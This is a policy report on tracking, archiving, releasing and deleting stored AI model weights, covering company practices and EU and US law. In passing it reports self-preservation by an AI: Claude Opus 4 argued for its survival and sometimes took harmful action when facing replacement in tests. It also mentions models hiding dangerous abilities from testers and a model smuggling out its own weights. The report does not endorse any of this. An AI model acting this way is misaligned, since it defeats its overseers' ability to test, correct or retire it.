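# Tracking dormant and abandoned model weights from first save to deletion

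## Stored weights and sealed radioactive sources: what they are and how they go unattended

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. The largest language models have a trillion or more, and running one means combining those numbers with a user's text through multiplication and addition. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, or train it further to change its behavior, without the consent of the company that made it, so developers guard the weights of their current products. But they also hold many weights that nobody runs, including snapshots from training, products withdrawn from sale, and test variants that lack the usual safeguards.

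Stored weights are dormant while a known holder is responsible for them. They are abandoned once nobody is responsible for them or the holder does not know they exist. A copy can become abandoned without any change to the file, for example when the only engineer who knows what a folder contains leaves. To prevent this, every copy needs a custodian, the named person or body answerable for it. A registry has to record each copy, its location and its custodian, and someone has to check the registry periodically against what is actually in storage, which is called reconciliation.

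Few people have written about how much of this work AI developers should do, or how they should eventually dispose of old weights. Regulators of radioactive sources have faced similar questions for decades and have written a great deal about them.

### Why one training run leaves many copies

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training, sometimes with the extra data needed to resume. Developers save checkpoints mainly because hardware fails. A large model trains on thousands of synchronized chips, so one broken chip can halt the whole run and erase all progress since the last save.

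MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has calculated how often developers should save checkpoints during training. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips for 54 days and had 419 failures, nearly eight a day. A common rule of thumb is to risk no more than 5% of the work done between failures, which means saving about 20 checkpoints per expected failure, or 155 a day on a cluster of that size. On 100,000 chips, it would be 967 a day. At 155 a day, Meta would have saved about 8,400 checkpoints in 54 days. MLCommons puts one checkpoint of a model that size at 5.29 terabytes, so all of them would have filled about 44 petabytes.

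Presumably nobody keeps all that. Many checkpoints go only to drives inside the training machines, and the software copies a smaller number to shared storage. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025) counted the checkpoints that reached shared storage, using records from systems that his employer, the storage company VAST Data, runs for its customers. He found more than 85,000 from 40 production runs, or about 2,100 per run. In one run, of a model with around 800 billion weights, a new checkpoint arrived every 40 minutes. These counts don't show how many of the files were still there a year later, and no large developer appears to have published that number.

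Developers also keep checkpoints for study, though practice varies widely. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which studies how character traits emerge during training, uses two publicly released series. The developers of OLMo-3-7B published a checkpoint roughly every 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) over a run of about 6 trillion, or around 1,500 copies. The developers of Apertus-8B, a model of nearly the same size, published one about every 210 billion tokens over 15 trillion, or some 70 copies.

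A checkpoint can go dormant without anyone deciding that it should. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes the system ByteDance built for its own training runs. Evaluation software usually downloads a new checkpoint shortly after it appears. If training is going well, hardly anything reads the file after that. Once the file passes a set age, the system moves it from fast drives to slower, cheaper ones and redirects the old file path to the new location. The rule depends only on when the file last changed, so it applies equally to a failed experiment and to the best model the company has ever trained.

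### How large a copy is

A parameter is, for practical purposes, one weight. Developers commonly store each in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes.

That fits on one ordinary hard drive.

The data needed to resume training takes up much more space. Adam, the most common training algorithm, works from a 4-byte version of every weight because rounding to 2 bytes would erase very small corrections. For each weight it also keeps two running averages, one of recent corrections and one of their squares, at 4 bytes each. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on checkpoint storage, adds these to the 2-byte weight for a total of 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter. The trillion-parameter model then needs 14 terabytes, seven times the size of its weights alone. *LLMTailor* (2026) also gives seven as the minimum ratio.

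Published figures vary around that value because training software differs in what it saves. MLCommons allows 15 terabytes for a trillion parameters, of which 13.2 are the algorithm's working data, while MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* gives 18 for the same case. The best measurement is in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, by Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI. It reports a real checkpoint of 1,863 gibibytes, or 2.0 terabytes, for 166.7 billion parameters, which is 12 bytes per parameter. Their software leaves out the 2-byte weights and rebuilds them from the 4-byte version on loading. A full checkpoint is therefore between six and nine times the size of the model inside it.

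Even a modest run fills storage quickly at this rate. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a 102-billion-parameter model on 504 chips, with 406 bursts of checkpoint saving over 55 days. If each burst saved one checkpoint at 12 to 14 bytes per parameter and none were deleted, the checkpoints would occupy 500 to 580 terabytes, about a quarter of the cluster's total storage.

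In an inventory of stored weights, size is a poor guide to importance. A search for the largest objects in storage finds full checkpoints first, but a thief needs only the seventh of a checkpoint that is used to run the model, and compression to 4 bits per weight would shrink a trillion-parameter model to half a terabyte. File counts are not much more useful, because a single checkpoint can span many files. In the MLCommons benchmark, 1,024 processes write the trillion-parameter checkpoint together, and each produces at least one file. The Allen Institute's checkpoints store 4-byte weights and leave out the 2-byte version normally used to run a model, but anyone who has the 4-byte weights can round them down. Full checkpoints help a record-keeper because they carry some of their own history. Those that Tao and colleagues describe include the training step, the position in the training data,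 the configuration and a list of the data. A file containing only weights need not include any of this.

### The kinds of copy and the places they sit

Developers save other versions of a model besides its intermediate checkpoints. After the long first phase of training, on general text, they put the model through several further stages and usually save the result of each.

| Kind of copy | What it is | Trained-in refusals |
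|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoint | The model partway through a stage of training | Usually none, if it dates from the first phase |
| Base model | The model at the end of the first phase | None, or few |
| Helpful-only model | A variant trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals, kept for testing | Left out on purpose |
| Released version | The model that customers use | Yes |
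| Fine-tuned derivative | A released or base model trained further for some narrower purpose | Depends on the further training |
| Compressed derivative | A version with coarser numbers (quantized) or with parts removed (pruned) | Mostly those of its parent |

Stored copies multiply as developers release successive versions of a model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, lists five public versions of the Allen Institute's small OLMo-2-1B, from the base model to the finished assistant. The study used about 35 such models from ten or so lines, downloaded in the autumn of 2026, and recorded the identifying code of each exact version. Many companies probably could not identify their own stored models as precisely, though nobody has published a survey. Developers also add to the total by making derivatives of existing models.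 *Wasted large language models* (Husom, Nylund and Prillard, 2026) lists merging, which combines existing models into a new one, and adapters, small sets of added weights that change a larger model's behaviour without altering the model itself. An adapter is useless without that larger model, so a registry that lists only one of them is incomplete.

The first place to look for copies is the training cluster, where custody may be split between several organisations. The 40 runs in Lockwood's survey took place on 18 clusters belonging to AI cloud providers. Five organisations, including the chipmaker and the storage supplier, shared the monitoring of the cluster that Lablup describes. The developer may therefore own the weights but none of the drives that hold them. The next place to look is the backups, which are useful only if they are stored away from the cluster.

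Cloud partners that sell access to a model need its weights on machines they operate. Customers may hold copies under licence, or have fine-tuned versions stored on the developer's servers. Outside evaluators and government agencies mostly test a model through an interface, without holding its weights. But some tests require the weights, and a government may want a copy on its own closed network. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can register its own copies but cannot list the rest.

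### Deprecation, retirement, archiving and deletion

AI companies have exact terms for taking a model out of service. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a deprecated model still works but has a recommended replacement and a retirement date, and after retirement any request to it fails. OpenAI calls the last state "shutdown", and an earlier version of its *Deprecations* page also used "sunset". AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* uses "end-of-life" for the final state on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. These terms describe whether a customer's request will get an answer, but not what happens to the file of weights.

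Deprecation is the developer's announcement that it will withdraw a model, which runs as before until then. Retirement is the withdrawal from general service. Archiving means putting the weights into long-term storage, with a custodian and a record of what they are. Deletion means destroying every copy or making every copy unreadable, for instance by cryptographic erasure, which is the destruction of every copy of the key to encrypted data. Deprecation and retirement concern the service and don't change the stored copies, which are what archiving and deletion deal with. A company can carry out either pair without the other.

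The weights of a retired model may be dormant or still in use. Anthropic announced the deprecation of Claude Opus 3 on June 30, 2025 and retired the model on January 5, 2026 (Anthropic, *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). Between those dates, the company promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). Although "formally retired", Claude Opus 3 remained available to paid subscribers, and to others on request.

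OpenAI makes no such general promise in its deprecation policy, but it tells developers that in some cases they may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. To offer that, it would almost certainly have to keep the weights. Retirement dates also vary by platform. Anthropic's dates do not apply to Bedrock or to the version of Claude that Google manages on its own cloud, and AWS tells its customers to follow only AWS's dates. A partner can therefore still offer full service for a model that its developer has retired.

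Deletion is the hardest of the four events to establish. Erasing one file costs nothing and leaves no residue, as Husom and colleagues point out. They also concede that nobody can be certain a model has been discarded, because a copy may be running somewhere. An honest deletion record can cover only the copies the registry knew about.

### Sealed sources

A sealed source is radioactive material enclosed in a capsule and used in medicine, industry or research. Hospitals aim the radiation at tumours, and engineers use it to inspect welds in pipes. The capsule usually looks like a small, harmless piece of metal, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Disused sources*, but a strong source without its shielding can kill.

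The agency's terms for sources that have fallen out of use are more careful than anything the AI companies have. A disused source is one that nobody uses, or intends to use again, for the purpose that a regulator authorised. It may be spent, meaning that its radioactivity has decayed too far for the job, and still be dangerous. An orphan source, in IAEA's *Strengthening control over radioactive sources in authorized use* (2004), is hazardous enough to need regulation and yet outside any regulator's control, either because it never came under control or because someone abandoned, lost, misplaced, stole or improperly transferred it. The agency calls a source "vulnerable" if it is still under control, but so weakly that it could easily become an orphan. Legacy sources date from before the present rules, or from an institution that no longer exists. (In the AI companies' usage a "legacy" model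 is merely an old one that still runs.)

Dormant weights correspond roughly to disused sources, and abandoned weights correspond more loosely to orphan sources. The second match is looser because a source is an orphan when it is not under regulatory control, while weights are abandoned when no responsible holder remains.

Regulators of radioactive sources may offer a useful guide because they have spent decades dealing with small objects, valuable or dangerous or both, that outlive their use and sometimes their owner. The comparison has limits, most obviously that a source, unlike model weights, can't be copied. But according to the IAEA, most losses of control have been inadvertent, and the causes it lists would be familiar in any technology company: key staff leave, the owner goes bankrupt or dies, a plant closes or changes hands, or an object sits in storage for years. In 1977 a hospital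 in Juárez, Mexico, bought a radiotherapy machine that it could not yet afford to run and put it in commercial storage with no clear warning of the hazard. The senior staff who understood it left. Six years later a junior employee who knew the machine was there, but not what was in it, took it to sell as scrap metal.

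## What AI companies do with retired models, and the cases for keeping, releasing or deleting them

Anthropic has made the most detailed public promise about retired weights, though it is short. On November 4, 2025, it committed to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least the company's lifetime. Anthropic called this a small, low-cost first step. It also promised to interview each model when it is deprecated, write a report on the model's time in service, and keep the interview and report with the weights.

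By early December 2026, Anthropic's list of retirements included 20 model versions, 12 of which had already left service when the company made the promise. "All publicly released models" presumably includes those 12, but Anthropic did not list the models covered or confirm that it still had the weights of older ones such as Claude 1.0. "Significant internal use" is vaguer. A helpful-only variant that safety staff run every week might qualify, while one that a team built for a single experiment probably wouldn't. The promise almost certainly excludes intermediate checkpoints, so it may cover only a small part of the weights the company stores, although most people would want that part kept most.

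Anthropic did not say who looks after the archive, how many copies there are, where they are stored or what software is needed to run the weights, and it offered outsiders no way to check. The promise also covered only the company's lifetime. Mowshowitz pointed this out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* and suggested that Anthropic commit to having someone else take over the weights if it ceases to exist.

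Two months later, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), an account of the character and values it wants its models to have. In it, the company extends its November commitment, saying it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if it ceases to exist, though it names no successor or outside archive. The same passage also weakens the commitment by adding an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete.

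Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. The company chose to keep it available because many users and researchers were attached to its character. Anthropic also gave it a newsletter after the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them. Anthropic said it was not committing to do the same for every model, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. The company has retired seven more models since.

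The Opus 3 case provides little evidence about whether Anthropic can restore an archived model, because Opus 3's weights never went dormant. Anthropic has not had to retrieve them from long-term storage, find software that still runs them or return the model to service.

### OpenAI's hard drive and the several versions of GPT-4o

OpenAI has said much less. It removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on April 30, 2025, but developers could still use the model through its API, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 retires at the end of April* noted. In a post on X, which TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* dates to May 1, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would keep the weights on "a special hard drive to give to some historians in the future".

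Altman's public statement of intent should count for something, since he heads OpenAI. But it concerns one model, and he named no custodian, date or recipient. OpenAI was still running GPT-4 for developers at the time, so the hard drive would only have been a spare copy.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after users protested. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that the model would leave ChatGPT permanently on February 13. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that nothing would change for developers for now. It did not mention the weights. On OpenAI's forum, a developer asked in a thread titled *Developer api/concern gpt-4* whether the company preserves or deletes such weights. The developer wanted only disclosure, not access.

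Any answer about whether OpenAI kept GPT-4o would have to specify the version, because OpenAI changed the model behind the name more than once. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces some of these changes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. Developers could use the version then running in ChatGPT under a separate label, "latest", until OpenAI removed that too, four days after the February retirement. As of August 2026, the newest fixed version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered developers dated from November 2024. OpenAI had published no fixed version of the later model that ChatGPT users knew in 2025. It may well have kept those weights, but a registry that recorded only that GPT-4o was kept could be accurate and still leave out the version people were asking about.

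### Google, Meta and xAI

There is little evidence of what Google and Meta do with retired models. Mowshowitz, who reads the leading developers' announcements closely, wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs. One observer's impression from a year ago doesn't establish that either company lacks a policy. Meta could not discard its Llama models anyway, because they are open-weight.

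xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made a habit of releasing old models. It published the weights of Grok 1 in March 2024 and those of Grok 2 in August 2025, six months after it had unveiled Grok 3. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, the licence allows free use for research and non-commercial projects but forbids using Grok 2 to train other large models. European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry lists the finished model's weights as available, and the base model's as not provided. Even after the release, then, xAI presumably still has unreleased relatives of Grok 2 to look after.

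Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In February 2026 he answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would release it, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model* (2026). 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, an undated and weak source, says that xAI missed the deadline and the model was still proprietary. xAI may have released it since. Either way, the practice seems to rest on Musk's posts, which nobody can hold the company to.

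OpenAI has also published open weights, but not those of a retired flagship. In August 2025 it released a new model in two sizes, its first open model since GPT-2 in 2019 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). When a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing model weights earlier that year, he replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", that not all his colleagues agreed, and that the matter was not their highest priority. The programmer Simon Willison preserved the exchange on his blog.

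### What GPT-4o's users asked for

The campaign to save GPT-4o left a large record of what users want when a company retires a model. Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 posts published on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 1, 2025 to March 31, 2026, excluding replies, reposts and quote posts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu then used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify them according to written definitions. The model classified 57,419 posts as making sense by themselves. It separately classified each post's topic, any reason it gave for keeping GPT-4o, and any demand it made.

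About 40% of the intelligible posts gave a reason. Among those, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship with the model, and 31% cited its manner of responding. Users' rights came up in 29%, and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. A post could count towards two reasons. Nearly half of the intelligible posts, 27,560, made an explicit demand:

| What the post asked for | Posts | Share of posts with a demand |
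|---|---|---|
| Openness and accountability from OpenAI | 12,748 | 46% |
| Restored or continued access | 11,613 | 42% |
| An end to changes in the model's behaviour, such as automatic switching | 5,746 | 21% |
| More control for users over which model they get | 5,463 | 20% |
| An end to the stigma attached to GPT-4o's users | 3,563 | 13% |
| Recognition of the rights and welfare of users or AI | 3,371 | 12% |
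| A fairer transition to the replacement | 3,203 | 12% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 976 | 4% |
| Compensation or other redress | 311 | 1% |

Another 377 posts made some other specific demand, and a post could count under up to three headings.

The figure of 976 is strikingly small, and it includes calls for open weights and for running the model on one's own computer, so even fewer people can have been asking OpenAI simply to keep the file. Users mostly wanted the model running, and an archive that nobody can query would have met very few of their demands, except by leaving open the chance of a later return. However, Wu's data end less than seven weeks after the retirement, when many users may still have hoped to reverse it. Interest in preservation could have grown once that hope faded.

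The count is also uncertain. Wu has so far published agreement checks only for the coding of reasons, on 200 posts, and not for the coding of demands. On the kappa scale, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, five AI models scored between 0.64 and 0.76 on the six main reasons. A human researcher's agreement with the models' majority verdict ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. Those are decent scores for short, emotional posts, but they don't measure the reliability of the demands in the table above. The people who posted under the campaign's hashtag, ten times each on average, are also not a representative sample of GPT-4o's users.

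OpenAI's figure of 0.1% is also an imperfect measure of demand. The petition *Save GPT-4o* objects that free users could not select the model and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5 variants. OpenAI had confirmed in September 2025 that it might switch models partway through a sensitive conversation. The users who wanted GPT-4o were probably a small share of the total, but numerous enough to embarrass the company twice.

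### The case for keeping

Anthropic gave four reasons for its promise. Some users value particular models, and researchers still have much to learn from old ones. Some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. And models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason. All four reflect a wish to avoid irreversible decisions.

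Few people dispute the research argument for keeping weights. Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes as a critic of the announcement, dismisses talk of model welfare as science fiction but fully supports archiving weights. Archiving also costs little, because finished models take up far less storage than the checkpoints produced during training. Keeping a model in service is harder because, as Mowshowitz explains, engineers have to keep it compatible with changing systems, and the company must either hold machines ready for it or make users wait while it loads. He still thinks developers should offer access to their major old models, slower and at a higher price if necessary.

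The argument that keeping weights discourages bad behaviour is more contested. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the testers left it no ethical option, it sometimes took harmful action. Anthropic hopes that a model will find retirement less alarming if its weights are safe. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *On model weight preservation* that if people must adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI, they should not have built and deployed that AI. Mowshowitz argues that a record of cooperative behaviour is worth having because future models will know how developers treated earlier ones and will form expectations from it.

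Häggström seems right about what developers should avoid. But his point is a stronger argument against building such a model than against archiving one that already exists, and Anthropic already has some of these models. It is harder to determine whether the reassurance is true.

### Whether preserved weights do a model any good

Even if a model, or something associated with it, is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally, storing the model's weights doesn't necessarily help that being. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, considers the ways it might help and reaches a mostly doubtful conclusion.

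Much depends on what the moral patient would be. One candidate is the model itself. If it is an abstract object like the number 2, nobody can destroy it or needs to preserve it. If it exists only while some machine holds its weights, an archive keeps it in existence. But the essayist compares this to keeping a person's DNA. If a laboratory stored your DNA and later used it to create flourishing people, you would not have survived as one of them, and their happiness would not make up for harm done to you.

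The obvious reply is that a model's weights, unlike a person's DNA, contain its psychology. The essayist answers by imagining a twin in a distant galaxy who happens to have both your genes and your psychology. The twin's survival would still not be yours. This answer is good but perhaps incomplete, because nothing connects you to the twin, whereas a revived model would run on weights copied from the ones it had before.

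The patient might instead be a particular machine running the weights. To preserve it, a company would have to set that machine aside instead of using it for newer models. The essayist asked three chatbots for rough costs. They estimated that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost under $100 a year, and that keeping every machine that runs it would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much. These are guesses, but the gap is surely enormous. Or the patient might be a single conversation, which can run on several machines before it ends. A stored copy of the weights doesn't contain any of those conversations.

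The case for archiving is strongest if a being survives, or has what matters in survival, when it causes something else to share most of its psychology. Copying weights from one machine to another meets that test, so the original machine survives in any later copy, but a copy that nobody copies again has no successor. On this view it would matter which copy a company kept, and the essayist suggests keeping the weights on the hardware that first ran them. To follow that advice, a company would need a record of which copy came from which, and few companies are likely to have one.

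Besides survival, a model might simply want its weights kept, and a developer could train it to want that. The essayist wonders why anyone would choose this preference when they could as easily train a model to want 2 + 2 to equal 4, which takes nothing to satisfy. The essayist also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in conversation, said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. Such answers change with how the question is asked. Several people Mowshowitz quotes make the same complaint about Anthropic's retirement interviews, and want outsiders to conduct some of them.

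These doubts also weaken Anthropic's safety argument, since a capable model could follow the same reasoning and not be reassured by having its weights archived. The essayist still supports the promise, mainly because it sets a precedent for taking a model's possible interests seriously and avoiding irreversible steps. The weights' value for research and the benefit of keeping the decision reversible are enough to justify storing a few terabytes, even for people who find the philosophical arguments on both sides unpersuasive.

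### The case for releasing

The people who most want release are users who have lost a model and don't trust its maker to bring it back. *Save GPT-4o* asks OpenAI to publish the weights and architecture as a "legacy model" under a non-commercial research licence. A press release from the #keep4o community asks only for text-only weights, which would leave out the model's handling of images and sound. Publication would end users' dependence on one company's product decisions. It would also give historians the model without waiting for OpenAI to hand it over. One commentator in Mowshowitz's collection argues that releasing old models is the best thing for long-term safety.

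Developers usually object to open release because it could expose trade secrets. A retired model can reveal much about the design of its successors, and even Janus, a prominent advocate for old models whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that companies may reasonably protect themselves. Janus also worries about release on the models' behalf, and asks whether you would want your own brain to be open source. Anyone with the weights could retrain the model into something its makers, or the model itself, would have hated. Janus reports that Claude Opus 3 worries about corrupted versions of itself and would prefer to be kept by trustworthy stewards, accepting open release only if there is no other good option.

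The hardest objection to answer seems to be that releasing a model is permanent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* describes open-weight models as never really retiring. A company can keep its weights private and publish them in five years, when it knows more about their risks, but it can't take back weights it has already published. GPT-4o is an awkward case because some of what users wanted back was what OpenAI had set out to change. OpenAI considered it an improvement that users were less likely to rely on GPT-5 emotionally in unhealthy ways. According to Fortune (2026), users complained that the newer models had extra guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. If OpenAI released GPT-4o's weights, it could never add guardrails to the copies on other people's computers.

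Janus also suggests letting a trusted third party run old models for the public. This would preserve access without publishing the weights, but it would create another copy and another custodian to track.

### The case for deleting

Deletion has the fewest advocates. The best argument for it comes from Häggström, who accepts that the combined reasons for keeping weights are considerable. He argues that safety testing before release can miss dangerous abilities, because a capable model might hide them and because, since GPT-4 in 2023, people have kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release. He imagines that a future Claude has been in service for some time when someone discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Anthropic would have to shut it down at once. If it then kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model or a related AI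 might smuggle them out. In a severe enough case, he argues, keeping the weights would be reckless, and Anthropic ought to break its promise to keep them. Because he finds this scenario plausible, he concludes that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

This is a strong argument against an unconditional promise. Anthropic's current promise allows exceptions in "extreme cases", which might include a discovery of that kind, although the only example the company gives is a legal one. *Model weight preservation* finds Häggström's worry fairly compelling and adds that nobody would believe an absolute promise anyway, so an explicit safety exception should make the commitment more credible.

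The main argument against deletion is that it destroys evidence. Safety researchers would most want to examine a model with an unexpected and dangerous ability, to find out how the ability arose and why the tests missed it. A commenter on Häggström's post proposed a compromise of holding the weights offline in a maximum-security facility, letting researchers study them there for a fixed period, and then deleting them. This would reduce the risk of theft but not remove it, and someone would have to make sure the weights were deleted on schedule.

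The developer also has to delete every copy, including backups and copies held by cloud partners. If a thief already has a copy, deleting the rest leaves the developer unable to study the model it has to defend against.

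## What laws and security guidance require for stored weights

A developer that keeps a retired model must continue to protect it, and one that deletes a model may have to prove that it did. There is little law on either point. Lawmakers have mostly focused on models that companies are about to release or already sell. The few rules that cover stored weights mainly address theft and rarely address the risk that a company will lose track of them.

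### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed text comes from the EU, whose AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The practical detail is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that choose to sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show compliance another way.

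Under Commitment 6, a signatory must protect a model and the physical infrastructure that holds it until the signatory either publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. This duty continues after the signatory withdraws the model from sale, although the Code's separate duty to monitor how people use a model on the market ends at retirement.

Each company decides which attackers to defend against, but it must plan for outsiders about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also plan for insider threats, including accidental leaks and a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

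Appendix 4.2 of the Code lists the protections for "unreleased model parameters", meaning weights. Signatories must keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds them, control access to those devices, and set up alerts for any copying of weights to devices they don't manage. They must encrypt weights in transit and in storage "as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security, and keep the keys in a dedicated security chip. They may decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't retain them. The appendix also covers hardware that protects weights while a model is running, and physical access to data centres. A signatory that departs from any of these measures must use another that achieves the same objective.

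No other law discussed here comes as close to requiring a proper registry of weights. Its stated objective, "accountability over all copies", is the right one, but the measure concerns where weights are stored, so a company could arguably satisfy it with a list of drives. The appendix doesn't require the registry to identify the model in each copy, name a custodian or record when someone made the copy, and it doesn't require reconciliation. Signatories must check at least every six months which people and programs may access weights in use, but this check of permissions would not find a forgotten file. A demanding regulator might argue that nobody can be accountable for all copies without these records and reconciliation, a reading the text allows but doesn't state.

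The Code's glossary doesn't define "unreleased", but a retired model should count as unreleased if the company never published its weights. Commitment 6 allows only publication or secure deletion to end the protection, and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. It is therefore almost certainly wrong to limit the word to models that have not yet gone on sale, which would exclude a retired flagship from Appendix 4.2. The glossary doesn't define secure deletion either, so a company has to judge for itself when it has done enough to end the duty.

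An exemption in Commitment 6 matters more than either omission. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it, though that may not hold for every old model. Because downloadable models keep improving, nearly every stored model eventually becomes exempt, and the company doesn't have to notify anyone when this happens. The registry duty lapses along with the rest of the commitment, starting with the oldest copies, which a company is most likely to forget.

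The exemption also leaves unclear whether a model must be inferior at everything or only overall, which would matter for an old model with one unusual and dangerous skill. The glossary treats each version of a model separately for this comparison, so a careful company would have to repeat it for every variant it stores.

If someone steals weights, a signatory to the Code must report the breach within five days of becoming aware of it. The Code defines exfiltration as access or transfer by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. A company that can't find one of its copies, and has no reason to suspect theft, apparently doesn't have to report the missing copy.

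### Who has signed, and who checks

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that had signed the whole Code by August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list, but the Act still applies to them if they offer models in Europe that meet its criteria.

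The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions, Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cybersecurity was among the subjects, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

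In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These powers would do little about stored weights, since the developer would presumably keep its own copies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents and the security changes they had since made.

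Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit, even though they assumed the duties would fall on only 5 to 15 companies. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three campaign groups and their supporters, who complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves.

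Each signatory of the Code sends the AI Office a report describing its security measures, but keeps its registry inside the company. The Code calls for outside security reviews only if a company's own expertise is inadequate. The AI Office could ask to see a registry, but probably no one outside these companies has yet compared one with what is in storage.

### California and New York

California's law is much shorter on the subject. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. If the developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer.

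The act doesn't require a registry, set an encryption standard or specify a date or event after which protection may stop. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes the bill as "very light-touch" and confirms that it prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company could probably comply by publishing a framework that never mentions old models, but it must follow whatever framework it publishes. If it promised there to keep a registry of every copy, failing to keep one would break the law.

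The act doesn't define "unreleased" either, and its meaning is harder to settle. Developers must publish the "release date" of each new model they deploy, which suggests that a model is released when customers can use it. If so, the clause doesn't cover the weights of a model that was once on sale. But "unreleased" in the clause describes the weights, and a company that sells only access through an interface never releases them, so the clause could still apply. The act also lists "storage" of a model among the activities that can create a catastrophic risk. The second reading fits a rule about theft better, since a thief can do as much with a model that has been on sale as with one that hasn't. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question.

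California requires developers to report stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death, injury or some other catastrophic harm. Legislators narrowed the definitions of several kinds of incident in this way before the bill passed. A developer that lost its whole archive to hackers could therefore have to report the theft to the EU within five days, but not to California until the theft caused such harm.

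The revenue test creates another gap, which lawmakers may not have intended. It is based on the previous calendar year, so a failing developer whose revenue drops below $500 million no longer has to maintain a framework the year after. That is about when its staff start leaving and its weights are most likely to be left without a custodian.

California's attorney general enforces the act and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An earlier version of the bill had a $10 million maximum and required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped both. Without auditors, the state will probably learn of a disorganized archive only if an employee reports it, and the act protects some employees who do.

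New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) repeats California's clause on unreleased weights word for word, but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) repeats California's thresholds and its narrow definition of an incident, and also leaves "unreleased" undefined. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

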